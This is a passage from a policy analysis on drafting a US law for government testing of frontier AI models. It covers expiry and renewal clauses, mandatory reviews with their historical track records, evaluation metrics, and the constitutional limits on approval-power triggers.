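Some laws allow extra time before they expire. The U.S. bankruptcy law of 1800 was to last five years "and from thence to the end of the next session of Congress". Canada's government may extend the Bank Act's end date once, by up to six months, and the Act allows more time if an election intervenes. A testing law could likewise let the Secretary of Commerce grant one extension of up to six months. Allowing more than one would invite the repeated short extensions that the cyber law has had.

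### Unfinished tests and confidential data

A developer might submit a model on 10 June when the duty ends on 30 June. Requiring CAISI to stop testing at once would give developers an incentive to submit late and wait, but letting it continue indefinitely would mean the duty hadn't really ended. The 1800 bankruptcy law let officials finish any case they had already begun when it expired. A testing law could do the same, with a limit of perhaps 60 days.

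Existing orders against dangerous models should remain in force after the testing duty ends, under their own rules for review and removal. Otherwise, a developer could release a model that the government had restricted a week earlier, although the model would be just as dangerous. A general federal statute already preserves penalties that a company incurred before a temporary law expired, unless that law provides otherwise.

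These protections can also remove the urgency to act, as happened when court approval kept Section 702 surveillance going. The approval prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but months later Congress still hadn't acted. Colorado limits the delay by putting regulation by an agency that the legislature fails to renew into a one-year wind-up, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Colorado's legislature meets every year, so its members get a second chance to renew the agency before it closes. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains that an abolished agency in Texas may also continue business for up to a year. But the Texas legislature normally meets only every other year, so the extra time is mostly for winding up the agency's affairs.

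A clause for unfinished AI tests should be closer to the Texas approach. It should cover only models that CAISI already has, so that CAISI stops receiving new ones on the end date and Congress notices.

By the end date, CAISI may hold source code, model weights, test results and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses. The cyber law is a useful precedent because its protections continue to apply to information that companies shared before it expired. Without a similar rule, developers might become less willing to cooperate as the end date approached.

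Once the duty to test has ended, the government has little reason to keep copies of model weights, which could do great harm if stolen. CAISI could return or destroy its copies within 90 days, unless a court case or an active order requires them. It should keep the scores, the graded answers and its methods, because Congress will need them to decide whether to bring the law back, and a revived programme would need them as a baseline. If CAISI has found a serious weakness, it should tell the developer before it closes the file.

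### What developers might want renewed

An access-only law would find it harder than a licensing law to attract industry support for renewal. Drug companies pay for faster reviews because they can't sell a new drug without approval. Under a licensing law, AI developers would similarly need somebody in the office to sign the licence. Under an access-only law, they may release a model whatever the tests find, so a faster test is worth much less to them and the law has to offer them something else.

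CAISI can help developers with security by giving them test results, classified information about attackers and tasks that are too dangerous to publish. Some companies evidently value working with CAISI, because they volunteered to do so. But they could keep getting the same help voluntarily after the duty ended, so it gives them little reason to lobby for renewal.

**Protection from lawsuits.** A court might presume that a developer took reasonable care if it submitted its model, followed CAISI's advice and disclosed what it knew. This presumption would be valuable to a company facing large claims, and it could be limited to models released while the law was in force. But industry support doesn't guarantee renewal. Congress has let the cyber law's legal protection expire even though it is popular with industry.

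Developers badly want freedom from differing state rules. If federal pre-emption of those rules ended together with the testing provisions, as it might under the Great American AI Act, developers would have to support a new federal law or face differing state rules again. However, Congress could later extend the pre-emption alone in a spending bill. Tying the two together also gives people who prefer strict state laws a reason to let the federal law expire.

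**Access to government customers.** OpenAI has proposed barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that CAISI hasn't evaluated. If that rule were permanent but the duty to test and CAISI's authority to evaluate models for federal buyers expired, agencies could keep using models already evaluated but couldn't adopt new ones. Developers would lose future sales, and the departments that buy from them would ask Congress to act. This resembles the threat in Canada's Bank Act on a much smaller scale, since the public could still use every model.

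The last of these is probably the most promising, because the loss would be immediate and would fall partly on the government itself. But the armed forces might have to use older models while an adversary used newer ones, so Congress would probably insist on an exception for urgent needs. If officials could use the exception freely, the threat of loss would disappear. Limiting the number or length of exceptions would preserve some of it.

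CAISI could also charge fees, as the FDA does. Fees would protect its budget from yearly disputes in Congress and let it hire enough testers to meet its deadlines. But if developers could release their models after a missed deadline, as OpenAI proposes, they would have little reason to pay for testing to finish on time. They might accept fees in exchange for one of the other benefits. An agency that relied on a handful of companies for funding, and negotiated with them every five years, would also find it awkward to criticise their products.

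Kysar's objection applies again if the law gives developers any of these benefits. Developers would then have something to lose, so legislators could make them pay for each renewal, and the companies could ask for weaker tests in return. The Texas Public Policy Foundation complains that special interests have used Texas's "must pass" renewal bills to expand government, but such bills can just as easily reduce a regulator's powers. A drafter who wants renewal to strengthen a testing law therefore needs allies who will bring their own proposal when the law comes up for renewal.

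The FDA's timetable is worth copying for that reason. For a law that ends on 30 June 2033, CAISI could begin public meetings in the summer of 2031 with outside scientists and safety groups as well as developers. It would publish draft changes a year later and send Congress a finished bill by 15 January 2033. Congress could ignore the bill, but if an incident made members want stronger powers that spring, they would have a text ready.

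## Writing a review that leads to a decision

If CAISI sent Congress a renewal bill in January 2033, members would want evidence of whether several years of compulsory testing had changed anything, and they would have reason to distrust an answer from the agency that did the testing. A mandatory review can supply that evidence, provided that someone carries it out and someone else has to respond to it.

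### Who has the duty

An *agency report*, such as the yearly plan in S. 2938, costs little and is quick to produce because the agency already holds the data. But officials seldom conclude that their own programme is useless or that they were too lenient with a company.

An *independent evaluation* comes from a body outside the agency, such as GAO or a commission of experts. American air safety has a permanent evaluator, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and recommends changes. The FAA decides whether to adopt them. Congress made the Board fully independent in 1975, after a controversy over cargo doors that had failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) cites a count of well over 10,000 recommendations from the Board, more than 80% of which the authorities had adopted. That figure counts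 trivial and vital recommendations equally, but it suggests that an evaluator can have influence without the power to change the rules.

A *duty on the legislature* requires members to debate, hold hearings or vote. In Canada, for example, a parliamentary committee must review the Environmental Protection Act every five years. This is the only type that puts the question directly to the people who can change the law. It is also the hardest to enforce, because the legislature would have to enforce it against itself.

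### How often reviews happen

#### British regulations

Many British regulations require the responsible department to review them within five years. The department should ask whether the regulation met its objectives, whether it had unintended effects and whether there is still a case for it, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Defra improves performance on Post Implementation Reviews, but other departments lag behind* (2025). Ministers then decide whether to keep, amend, repeal or replace it.

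The Committee, an independent body that checks the quality of this work, counted 85 overdue reviews in April 2025, more than 40% of which concerned transport (*Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments*, 2025). It published a league table and got the heads of eight departments to promise improvement. By December the number had fallen to 47. It was still 47 in May 2026, because new reviews were becoming overdue while departments made little progress on the old ones (*Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews*, 2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which handles AI policy, had promised to clear its backlog by April but still had four reviews outstanding.

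These figures include the number of late reviews but not the total number due. The figures for the environment department are more complete. Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews* reported a watchdog's finding that the department had missed the date, or never finished the review, in 49 of 56 cases. The other seven reviews weren't due yet, so the department had completed none on time.

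Outside attention seems to have helped the same department publish more reviews. It published one in 2022, 25 in 2023 and 37 in 2024, according to a letter from its most senior official summarised in Beyond the Vote (2025). The reviews may have become less thorough as their number grew, but these counts would not show that.

#### American air quality standards

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. Congress added this requirement in 1977 as a last-minute detail while reconciling the House and Senate bills. E&E News' *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA* reported that EPA has rarely kept to the schedule. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm update, shows that five of the six reviews were overdue by April 2026. EPA last finished a carbon monoxide review in 2011, so the next was about ten years late.

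Late reviews have still been valuable. McCray and colleagues found that EPA had completed reviews for all six pollutants since 1977, tightening some standards and relaxing others. The rules on airborne particles first covered visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres across, and then those under 2.5, as studies showed that the smallest particles were most strongly associated with harm. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. That funding may have mattered as much as the timetable, because without new evidence reviewers can only repeat earlier arguments.

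#### European review clauses

EU institutions agreed in 2016 to consider including a review clause whenever they write legislation. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) keeps a rolling checklist of the reviews these clauses require, so that parliamentary committees can see which reports the Commission owes them. The Commission's first two reports on the EU's data protection law, due in May 2020 and May 2024, were about one and two months late, respectively. That is far better than the British or American record, but this law is one of the most closely watched in Europe, so it is probably not typical.

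Whether a review is on time also depends on what counts as a review. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's institutions, noted that the Commission uses many names for these documents, including "evaluation", "fitness check" and "report", and that some take stock of a law without evaluating it. If a testing law requires only a "report", the Commission could meet the deadline by listing the tests, without evaluating the law.

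#### National emergencies

The US Congress has the worst record. It passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to check emergency powers, after a special Senate committee had investigated how Presidents used them (U.S. Senate, *Senate Report 118-316*). Under the Act, within six months of a declaration and every six months while the emergency lasts, "each House of Congress shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it (statute as reprinted by the U.S. House of Representatives).

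The first emergency under the Act began in November 1979, over the American hostages in Iran. Congress started reviewing emergencies only in 2019, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. By then 78 of these six-month periods had passed for the Iran emergency alone.

The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that both houses read the clause as allowing a fast vote if a member proposes one, not as requiring a vote. A federal appeals court agreed in 1987. Opponents of the trade embargo on Nicaragua had argued that the underlying emergency was no longer valid because Congress had never considered ending it. The court replied that the clause gives people who want to end an emergency a chance to force a vote, and that the emergency continues if nobody forces one.

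The Niskanen Center blames the lack of votes on a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, after which Congress could end an emergency only by a measure that the President could veto. The ruling made a vote less useful, but it can't explain why Congress held none between 1979 and 1983. A simpler explanation is that an emergency continued if members did nothing, and few had any reason to raise the matter.

The procedure has some value. In 2019 members used it to force votes on President Trump's emergency declaration to pay for a border wall. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but the President vetoed the resolution. In 2023 the same procedure produced a law ending the COVID-19 emergency, about a month before the administration planned to end it anyway. But in March 2025 the House suspended the deadlines for resolutions about certain tariff emergencies by declaring that the remaining days of the session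 would not count as days. According to POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, more than 40 emergencies are in force. A bill from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would require Congress to approve emergency declarations, so an emergency's supporters would have to assemble the majority.

#### A search for reviews that worked

McCray and colleagues looked for American programmes that practised what they call *planned adaptation*. To qualify, a programme had to commit in advance to reconsidering its policy from scratch and make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that purpose. They assembled 32 initiatives from a survey by two government lawyers, their own enquiries and a list of government-wide reforms. They then checked whether each had happened and had dealt with the substance of the rules.

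More than half failed that check. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had kept any of them. Some of the rest had changed rules without gathering evidence, and others had only gathered evidence. One of these was an active programme of highway safety studies whose staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a revision.

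Five initiatives were left, covering air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The search was informal and may have missed good programmes as well as bad ones, so five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate. But the five share two features that a drafter can copy. The people who assess the evidence work separately from the people who decide on the rule, and the demand for reviews generally came from outside the agency. Regular reviews also depend on funding. Scientists updated the human nutrition standards about every five years until their core funding ended in 1995, and since then have done so only when they could find sponsors.

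### What a deadline is worth

*Deadlines in administrative law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) measures how agencies responded to deadlines in American rulemaking from the late 1980s to 2003, using the federal government's published list of planned rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* gives the main figures. Only about 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and agencies met 27% of those deadlines. Rules with a deadline took about 100 days less than others, and the average rule took 511 days.

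A deadline may speed an agency up even if the agency misses it. Comparing rules with and without deadlines isn't quite fair, though, because Congress tends to set deadlines for the more important rules, which may be harder to write or may get more staff. Gersen and O'Connell also found that agencies facing a deadline were more likely to issue interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. An agency with a review due could similarly meet its deadline by publishing a superficial review.

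Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, used the same government list for 1995 to 2014. It yielded more than 4,320 deadlines for 58 agencies, of which nearly 2,700 had usable information on compliance. Agencies met between 46% and 51% of deadlines, depending on which ones Atherley included. The rate is probably higher partly because Atherley counted interim rules as full compliance and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when a date was vague.

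The rate was nearly 80% for deadlines set by courts. Some of that difference must come from agencies' fear of displeasing a judge. But courts usually get involved after the agency has had years to work, and many court deadlines are dates the agency agreed to in a settlement. The figures therefore exaggerate how much a lawsuit would help with a review that nobody had started.

Neither study directly measures how often agencies complete reviews, and Atherley's analysis concentrates on direct orders to issue rules. If agencies miss the deadlines for half or more of those rules, they are unlikely to be more punctual with a report that binds nobody. *A Race for the Regs* found that Congress is more likely to set deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, which is also when, according to the study, deadlines should work better. But a review due four years after enactment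 may fall to an administration that never wanted the law.

### Who can sue

A person harmed by an agency's delay can ask a federal court to compel the agency to act, but only if the law requires the specific action. A court therefore can't compel a review under a clause that says the Secretary "may" review the testing programme.

Even "shall review" can be too weak to make an agency finish a review. In October 2011, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Department of the Interior began reviewing how it studied the environmental effects of offshore drilling, but it then took no further action. An environmental group sued, and in 2017 the court refused to order the Department to finish. The judge held that the provision obliged officials "to review" their procedures but did not plainly oblige them to complete the review. A drafter should instead use wording such as "complete and publish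 by 30 June 2031".

If an agency misses a deadline set by statute, whether a judge must order it to act depends on where the plaintiff sues. Two federal appeals courts, which together cover most of the western states, hold that the judge must. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., weighs the missed deadline along with other factors, including whether human health is at stake and what other work the agency would have to put off. If the statute sets no deadline, most courts use a similar balancing test and often find a delay unreasonable after two or three years.

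A court can normally only set a new date, not dictate what the agency concludes. EPA agreed in 2009 to update its lead dust standards, for example, and eight years later a court gave it 90 days to propose a rule.

A requirement to send a review only to Congress may be unenforceable in court. Appeals courts in 1988 and 1998 declined to review reports of this kind, reasoning that Congress can judge for itself whether it got what it asked for. But Atherley points out that Congress cannot in practice sue the agency either. The oversight plan in S. 2938 would probably have the same problem. However, in 2007 a federal judge in California did order the government to produce an overdue climate assessment, which appeared the following May. A duty to publish the review makes a lawsuit easier, because courts sometimes accept that people are harmed when they are denied information they have a legal right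 to.

The law can also authorise citizen suits, like those that forced EPA to reclassify St. Louis. Such suits also helped get overdue air quality reviews completed. EPA was due to review its 2010 limits for nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide in 2015. In April 2017, a court-approved settlement set a timetable for both reviews (EPA, *Consent Decree Establishing Schedule for Final ISA*, 2017), and EPA finished them in 2018 and 2019.

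However, citizen suits depend on somebody wanting the review. Jenner & Block report that environmental groups have stopped suing over late air quality reviews because they expect the current administration to reach conclusions they would dislike. (The present nitrogen dioxide review does have a court-approved timetable, according to EPA's *Nitrogen Dioxide (NO2) Primary Standards*.) In April 2026 several groups did sue over a different missed duty, to identify which areas violate the stricter 2024 particle limit, but in that case they knew what they would gain. Safety groups might likewise leave an AI review overdue if they thought the evaluator would recommend repeal.

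### Reviews that changed the law

Some mandatory reviews have led to new legislation, but their influence is easy to overstate. A government that already wants a new law may use the review as an occasion to announce it.

| Law under review | Report | New law passed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK emergency surveillance law of 2014 | June 2015 | November 2016 | 17 months |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | February 2023 | April 2024 | 14 months |
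| Japan's data protection act | December 2019 | June 2020 | 6 months |
| Canadian Environmental Protection Act, first review | June 1995 | September 1999 | 4 years 3 months |
| The same, review of 2007 | 2007 | No general revision followed | |
| The same, review of 2017 | June 2017 | June 2023 | 6 years |

#### British surveillance

In 2014 the British Parliament rushed through a law on keeping communications data. The law was due to expire at the end of 2016 and required the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, David Anderson, to examine surveillance powers in the meantime. He reported in June 2015. Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016, a month before the old law ended. The end date made some new law necessary, while Anderson's report and two other inquiries helped determine what was in it.

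The 2016 Act in turn required the Home Secretary to prepare a report between May and November 2022 on how the Act was working. The Home Office published the report in February 2023 and said that parts of the Act needed changing. Anderson, by then a member of the House of Lords, carried out a separate review and reported in June 2023. The government introduced a bill that November, and it became law in April 2024. Among other things, it relaxed the safeguards on certain large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy.

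The bill came after the two reports, and ministers presented it as their answer to them. But the intelligence agencies wanted these changes anyway, and the department that wrote the first report also controlled the bill. The review probably affected when Parliament dealt with the subject more than whether it did. It also gave the state more power, which may surprise people who think of reviews as a restraint on government.

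#### Japanese data protection

A 2015 amendment required Japan's government to review its data protection act every three years and take any measures it found necessary. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the act, published an outline of reforms in December 2019, and parliament passed them in June 2020. The reforms required companies to report serious data breaches and raised to ¥100 million the maximum fine for a company that defied the Commission's orders.

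Here the review seems to have been a cause of the reforms, since it produced the proposals and the bill followed them closely. Some of the content came from a scandal. In 2019 a recruitment website was found to have sold employers predictions of which students would turn down job offers, and the reforms included a rule on that kind of data transfer. The next round was slower. The Commission published an interim report in June 2024, business groups objected to proposed financial penalties, and the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

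#### Canadian pollution law

Canada's committee does not control government bills. It reported on the first Environmental Protection Act in 1995, but the government's first bill died when Parliament dissolved for the 1997 election. A second bill became law in 1999. The 2007 report led to no general revision. After the 2017 report, which made 87 recommendations, one bill died at the 2021 election and another passed in 2023, adding a right to a healthy environment.

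The link between the 2017 report and the 2023 law is looser than in Japan, because a government has many reasons to legislate over six years. But the committee had recommended recognising that right, and the government cited the committee's work when it proposed the bill.

In these cases, the law changed fastest where the reviewers could also prepare the bill. All three countries have parliamentary systems, in which a government with a majority can usually pass its bills. The United States does not, so the interval between an American review and a change in the law is likely to be closer to Canada's than to Japan's unless something else forces a vote.

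### The drafting choices

A testing law can combine all three duties. The dates below assume that the law ends on 30 June 2033 and that CAISI starts consulting on renewal in the summer of 2031.

| Choice | CAISI's report | Independent evaluation | Duty on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Every six months | 30 June 2031 | Hearing by 31 December 2031 |
| Questions | What did CAISI test, find and recommend? | Did testing reduce risk, and would approval power have reduced it further? | Should the law be stronger, stay the same or end? |
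| Test data | CAISI already holds it | A legal right to all of it, for staff with clearance | Classified briefing |
| Publication | Public figures, secret annex | Public report on the day Congress gets it | Public hearing, except for secret evidence |
| Response | Secretary corrects missing data | Secretary answers each recommendation within 90 days | Committee reports a bill or explains why not |
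| If late | Evaluator may publish CAISI's raw figures | Evaluator publishes its draft and evidence | Any member may move to bring up a bill |

The law should require the evaluator to answer specific questions, such as whether approval power would have changed what happened to any particular model. Answering that question requires examining cases, whereas an evaluator asked only whether the programme "is effective" can reply that it is partly effective. The law should also require draft amendments for each change the evaluator recommends.

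An independent review is most likely to fail because the evaluator can't get the data. Developers will say their test results are trade secrets, CAISI will say some of them are classified, and both will often be right. The evaluator's staff therefore need security clearances and a duty of confidentiality, and the law has to give them a right of access from the start. CAISI also has to keep records from the first day, because nobody can reconstruct in 2031 what a developer planned to do in 2028.

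Congress once withheld part of the budget of certain transport offices until the agency issued a rule, the Congressional Research Service notes. A severe penalty for a late review, however, can reward people who delay it. Opponents of testing would try to hold up the evaluation if lateness ended the testing duty, and CAISI could gain by supplying data slowly if lateness extended it. Publishing the unfinished draft favours neither side as clearly, and it gives Congress whatever evidence exists.

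The duty on Congress is the weakest item in the table, because either house can ignore it or suspend it, as the House did with the Medicare procedure. Still, giving any member the right to bring up a bill is more useful than requiring everyone to vote, because it takes only one willing member.

### What an AI review should count

Supporters of access and supporters of approval disagree partly about facts. Approval power would add little if developers nearly always fix what testers find, but access is not enough if they often release dangerous models anyway. CAISI can collect the relevant figures cheaply if the law defines them in advance.

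The review should list every covered model, whether CAISI asked to test it, and whether the developer gave full access, partial access or none. Partial access should have its own column because a developer that submits a model but withholds its internals hasn't refused outright. The list should also show which models CAISI had no staff to test or did not finish testing in time. Otherwise, readers could mistake a lack of agency resources for full cooperation by developers.

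A low count of risks found before release could mean that models are safe or that the tests are poor. To tell which, the evaluator also needs a count of the dangers that others discovered after release in models CAISI had passed. The evaluator should separate risks that CAISI found first from those the developer had already reported, because only the risks CAISI found first show what government testing adds.

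**Changes developers made.** A company that strengthens its safeguards after a test may have planned to do so all along. CAISI could ask each developer to file its release plan before seeing the results, then compare the plan with what the developer released. A developer might hold back an easy improvement until after the test to look responsive, so the evaluator should check whether each change worked when CAISI repeated the test.

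The number of **models released despite warnings** is the count most directly relevant to approval power. A "warning" should mean a written recommendation to delay the release or add a specific safeguard. The review should record whether the developer followed it fully, partly or not at all, the developer's reasons, and what happened afterwards. If a model released against advice causes no harm, that doesn't prove the warning wrong, because a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster will usually not cause one.

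In a hypothetical programme covering 40 models over three years, CAISI tests 34 and issues warnings about 12. Developers follow seven of the warnings and ignore the other five (42%), releasing those models without the recommended safeguards. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 15% to 72%, so the percentage alone can't show whether developers usually follow warnings. The evaluator would learn more by examining each of the five releases and asking whether an official with approval power would have stopped it on the evidence available at the time.

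People who want the law to expire need figures as well. For each model, the review should give the number of days between submission and result, the developer's staff costs and any delay to the release. It should also count the warnings that later proved mistaken. If CAISI had delayed 12 releases by a month each and seven of the warnings had been false alarms, Congress would have reason to cut the programme back and to hesitate before letting the same testers' results decide what a company may sell.

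## Keeping the provisions lawful in the United States

A developer whose model the government had blocked would probably sue, and it might not dispute the test results at all. It could argue that the Constitution forbids this kind of trigger, or that the statute never gave officials the power they used. American courts have ruled on many triggers in other fields, and their rulings depend heavily on who activates the power:

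| What activates approval power | Would a US court accept it? |
|---|---|
| A date in the statute | Yes |
| A finding by the Secretary of Commerce | Yes, if the statute gives enough guidance |
| A private assessor's result that no official can change | Probably not |
| A finding by the Comptroller General | Almost certainly not |
| A vote of one chamber or a committee | No |
| A vote of both chambers that never goes to the President | No |
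| A joint resolution | Yes |

### Findings by an official

The early cases concerned tariffs. In 1890 Congress let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides into the country free of duty. If the President found that a country exporting them charged unfair duties on American goods, he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and duties Congress had already set then applied. Importers objected that this let the President make law. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Field v. Clark* (1892), because Congress had fixed the consequence in advance. The President only had to establish a fact and decide how long the suspension should last.

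The Court pointed to a century of similar laws. One from 1866 banned cattle imports until the Treasury Secretary determined that cattle from a particular country would not spread disease. An AI law that forbids release until an official finds the safeguards adequate would have much the same structure.

A 1922 law let the President adjust a duty to match the difference between American and foreign production costs, and he raised the one on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court added that Congress may let an official decide when a law takes effect if the right time depends on future conditions. A power in an AI testing law that stays dormant until an official activates it rests on this reasoning.

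The same test applies today. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a law that makes telephone companies pay into a fund for rural and poor customers, with no cap on the amount. It did so because Congress had made clear both "the general policy" and "the boundaries" of the agency's authority. Congress must give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for one that settles a narrow technical point, so a power to license every frontier model would need more guidance than a power to hold back a single model. Even so, the test is lenient. According to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much, both in 1935.

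In the telephone case, the statute called the subsidised service "evolving", and the Court accepted this because the criteria for choosing services stayed fixed. By the same logic, Congress could define a dangerous capability and let CAISI replace the tests for it.

The agency also relied on a private company to calculate the payments. The Court allowed this because the agency reviewed the company's figures and could change them. A law that let private auditors block a model with no appeal to an official would be much easier to challenge in court. The Cantwell framework, which makes release depend on an independent audit, could avoid the problem by letting the Secretary overrule the auditor.

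### Why Congress can't activate the power by itself

Congress used to write "legislative vetoes" into statutes, giving officials a power while keeping the right to cancel particular uses of it. One such law let the Attorney General suspend a person's deportation and let either house overturn the decision. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down that veto. The Court held that overturning the decision changed someone's legal rights, so Congress had to do it by legislation, which must pass both houses and go to the President. The Court counted only four provisions of the Constitution that let one house act alone with the force of law, including the Senate's power to approve treaties.

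Activating an approval power would change a developer's rights, as would cancelling one, so the rule covers both. It also covers committees, which have even less authority than a full chamber.

An unlawful veto can leave its supporters worse off than having no veto at all. As Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha* records, the Court removed the veto and left the rest of the Act in force. Some senators might agree to give the Secretary approval power only because either house can cancel an order within 30 days. A court would strike out that veto and might well leave the Secretary's power in place. To prevent this, the law has to state that the power ends if the veto is struck out. The senators could also use a lawful substitute, such as delaying each order for 30 days while Congress decides whether to pass a law against it.

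*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) also prevents Congress from letting the Comptroller General activate an approval power by finding a testing programme inadequate. The case concerned a 1985 deficit law that had the Comptroller General calculate spending cuts that the President then had to carry out. Because Congress can remove the Comptroller General, the Court held that this officer may not execute the law. The Comptroller General can still review a testing programme and advise Congress. The 1985 law included a fallback in case a court rejected its procedure, under which the cuts would go to Congress as a joint resolution. An AI law could likewise name a second trigger.

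A joint resolution, like the one S. 2938 requires for a new definition, is lawful but slow because it has to pass like any other statute. If a power takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution of approval, a majority in either house can block it. If the power takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, a President who wants the power can veto the resolution, and 34 senators are enough to uphold the veto.

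### A vague clause and a specific one

Even when Congress has chosen a lawful trigger, a court has to decide what power it activates. Compare these two clauses:

> When circumstances warrant, the Secretary may take appropriate action to regulate advanced AI models.

> To prevent mass casualties, the Secretary may by written order forbid or set conditions on the release of a covered model if the Secretary finds from tests under section 4 that the model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The order applies until the developer's safeguards prevent that use.

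A Secretary who refused a release under the first clause would have to persuade a judge that "regulate" includes refusing. ASAE's *For Associations, the New Era of Administrative Law Brings Opportunities and Risks* (2026) explains that courts used to accept the executive's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still respect discretion that the statute clearly grants and usually defer to an agency's findings of fact. The Secretary would therefore have an advantage in a dispute over whether a model can guide a novice, but not over what "imminent catastrophic risk" means in the FRONTIER Act.

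The *major questions doctrine* makes vague wording even riskier, because courts applying it hesitate to read ambiguous text as granting powers of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court has used it to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the justices disagreed about how much the major questions doctrine matters. The case concerned a 1977 emergency law that lets the President "regulate" imports, which President Trump had used to impose tariffs on nearly every country. Six justices held that "regulate" does not include taxing, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

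Ronald Levin, a law professor, concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the major questions doctrine may matter less from now on, partly because Justice Barrett treats it as little more than ordinary interpretation. *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, stresses that a majority of the Court remains willing to use it. The difference matters little to a drafter, because the vague clause could easily lose under either approach.

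Calling AI a national security matter would not reliably protect a provision from the doctrine. In the telephone case, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine does not belong in national security or foreign policy. But the three justices who applied it to tariffs refused to make an exception for emergency laws or, where tariffs were concerned, for foreign affairs.

Congress can avoid most of this by being explicit. The Chief Justice contrasted the emergency law with statutes that plainly authorise tariffs. Those statutes use the word "duty", and many set limits or require findings first. One caps a surcharge at 15% and 150 days, and another requires an investigation, public hearings and a report. The specific AI clause similarly states the power to forbid release, the finding required to use it and when an order must end, and it limits each order to one model.

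These doctrines also make it harder for an agency to expand its powers under an access-only law without Congress. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes under its existing powers. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress did not grant the authority until 2009. CAISI would face at least as much resistance if it tried to use a right to test models as a right to refuse them. This gives some support to the hypothesis that access-only laws persist, and is a good reason to enact the dormant power at the start.

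### An agency that answers to the President

People who distrust both the developers and the White House might want an independent commission to make the finding. The Supreme Court made that much harder on 29 June 2026, when it held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. It also overruled the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can't protect the heads of any similar commission that wields executive power. Executive power includes writing rules for companies and deciding cases against them. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which a new AI agency wouldn't share.

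Nuclear licensing, an obvious model for AI approval, has the same problem. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026) introduces an essay on whether nuclear safety can survive presidential control.

Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority. If the President's party holds three of five seats, a rule requiring four votes gives the minority a say. But the President can now dismiss the minority members, and a board without a quorum can't make findings, which would suit a President who opposes regulation. A 45-day deadline for the Secretary's decision, with CAISI's recommended safeguards taking effect if the Secretary misses it, is probably better protection. The President could still order the Secretary to clear the model, but the Secretary would have to sign that decision and defend it.

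### Hearings, evidence and fines

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without due process. How much process a developer is due depends on what it stands to lose, how much another procedure would reduce mistakes, and how much that procedure would burden the government. Normally the developer should get notice, the reasons and a chance to reply before an order takes effect. In an emergency, officials may act first if they hold a hearing soon afterwards. Courts have long allowed this for seizures of spoiled food. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow this emergency pattern.

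Secret tests make it harder to give an AI developer a fair hearing. In 2012 President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence. In an AI case, almost all the important evidence might be classified, so the law should let lawyers and engineers with security clearance see it.

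The Secretary also needs to explain the order well. Wildermuth (2026) lists *Ohio v. EPA* among the Court's important recent rulings, in which the justices blocked major pollution restrictions because they found the agency's explanation inadequate. If the Secretary justified an order with a test score and did not respond to the developer's criticism of the test, the order would be open to the same challenge.

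Fines raise a separate issue, the right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through its own in-house judges. In June 2026 the Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's fines 8–1, because nobody has to pay them until the government wins a fresh trial before a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the system is lawful because the agency can't collect the money itself, charge interest or hold an unpaid fine against the company, and because its findings carry no weight at the trial.

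An AI law could copy that system for its daily fines, but the Department of Justice would usually decide whether to sue, and it might decline. Congress could let the AI agency bring its own cases instead. An order that only stops a release is different, because historically courts could issue such orders without a jury.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

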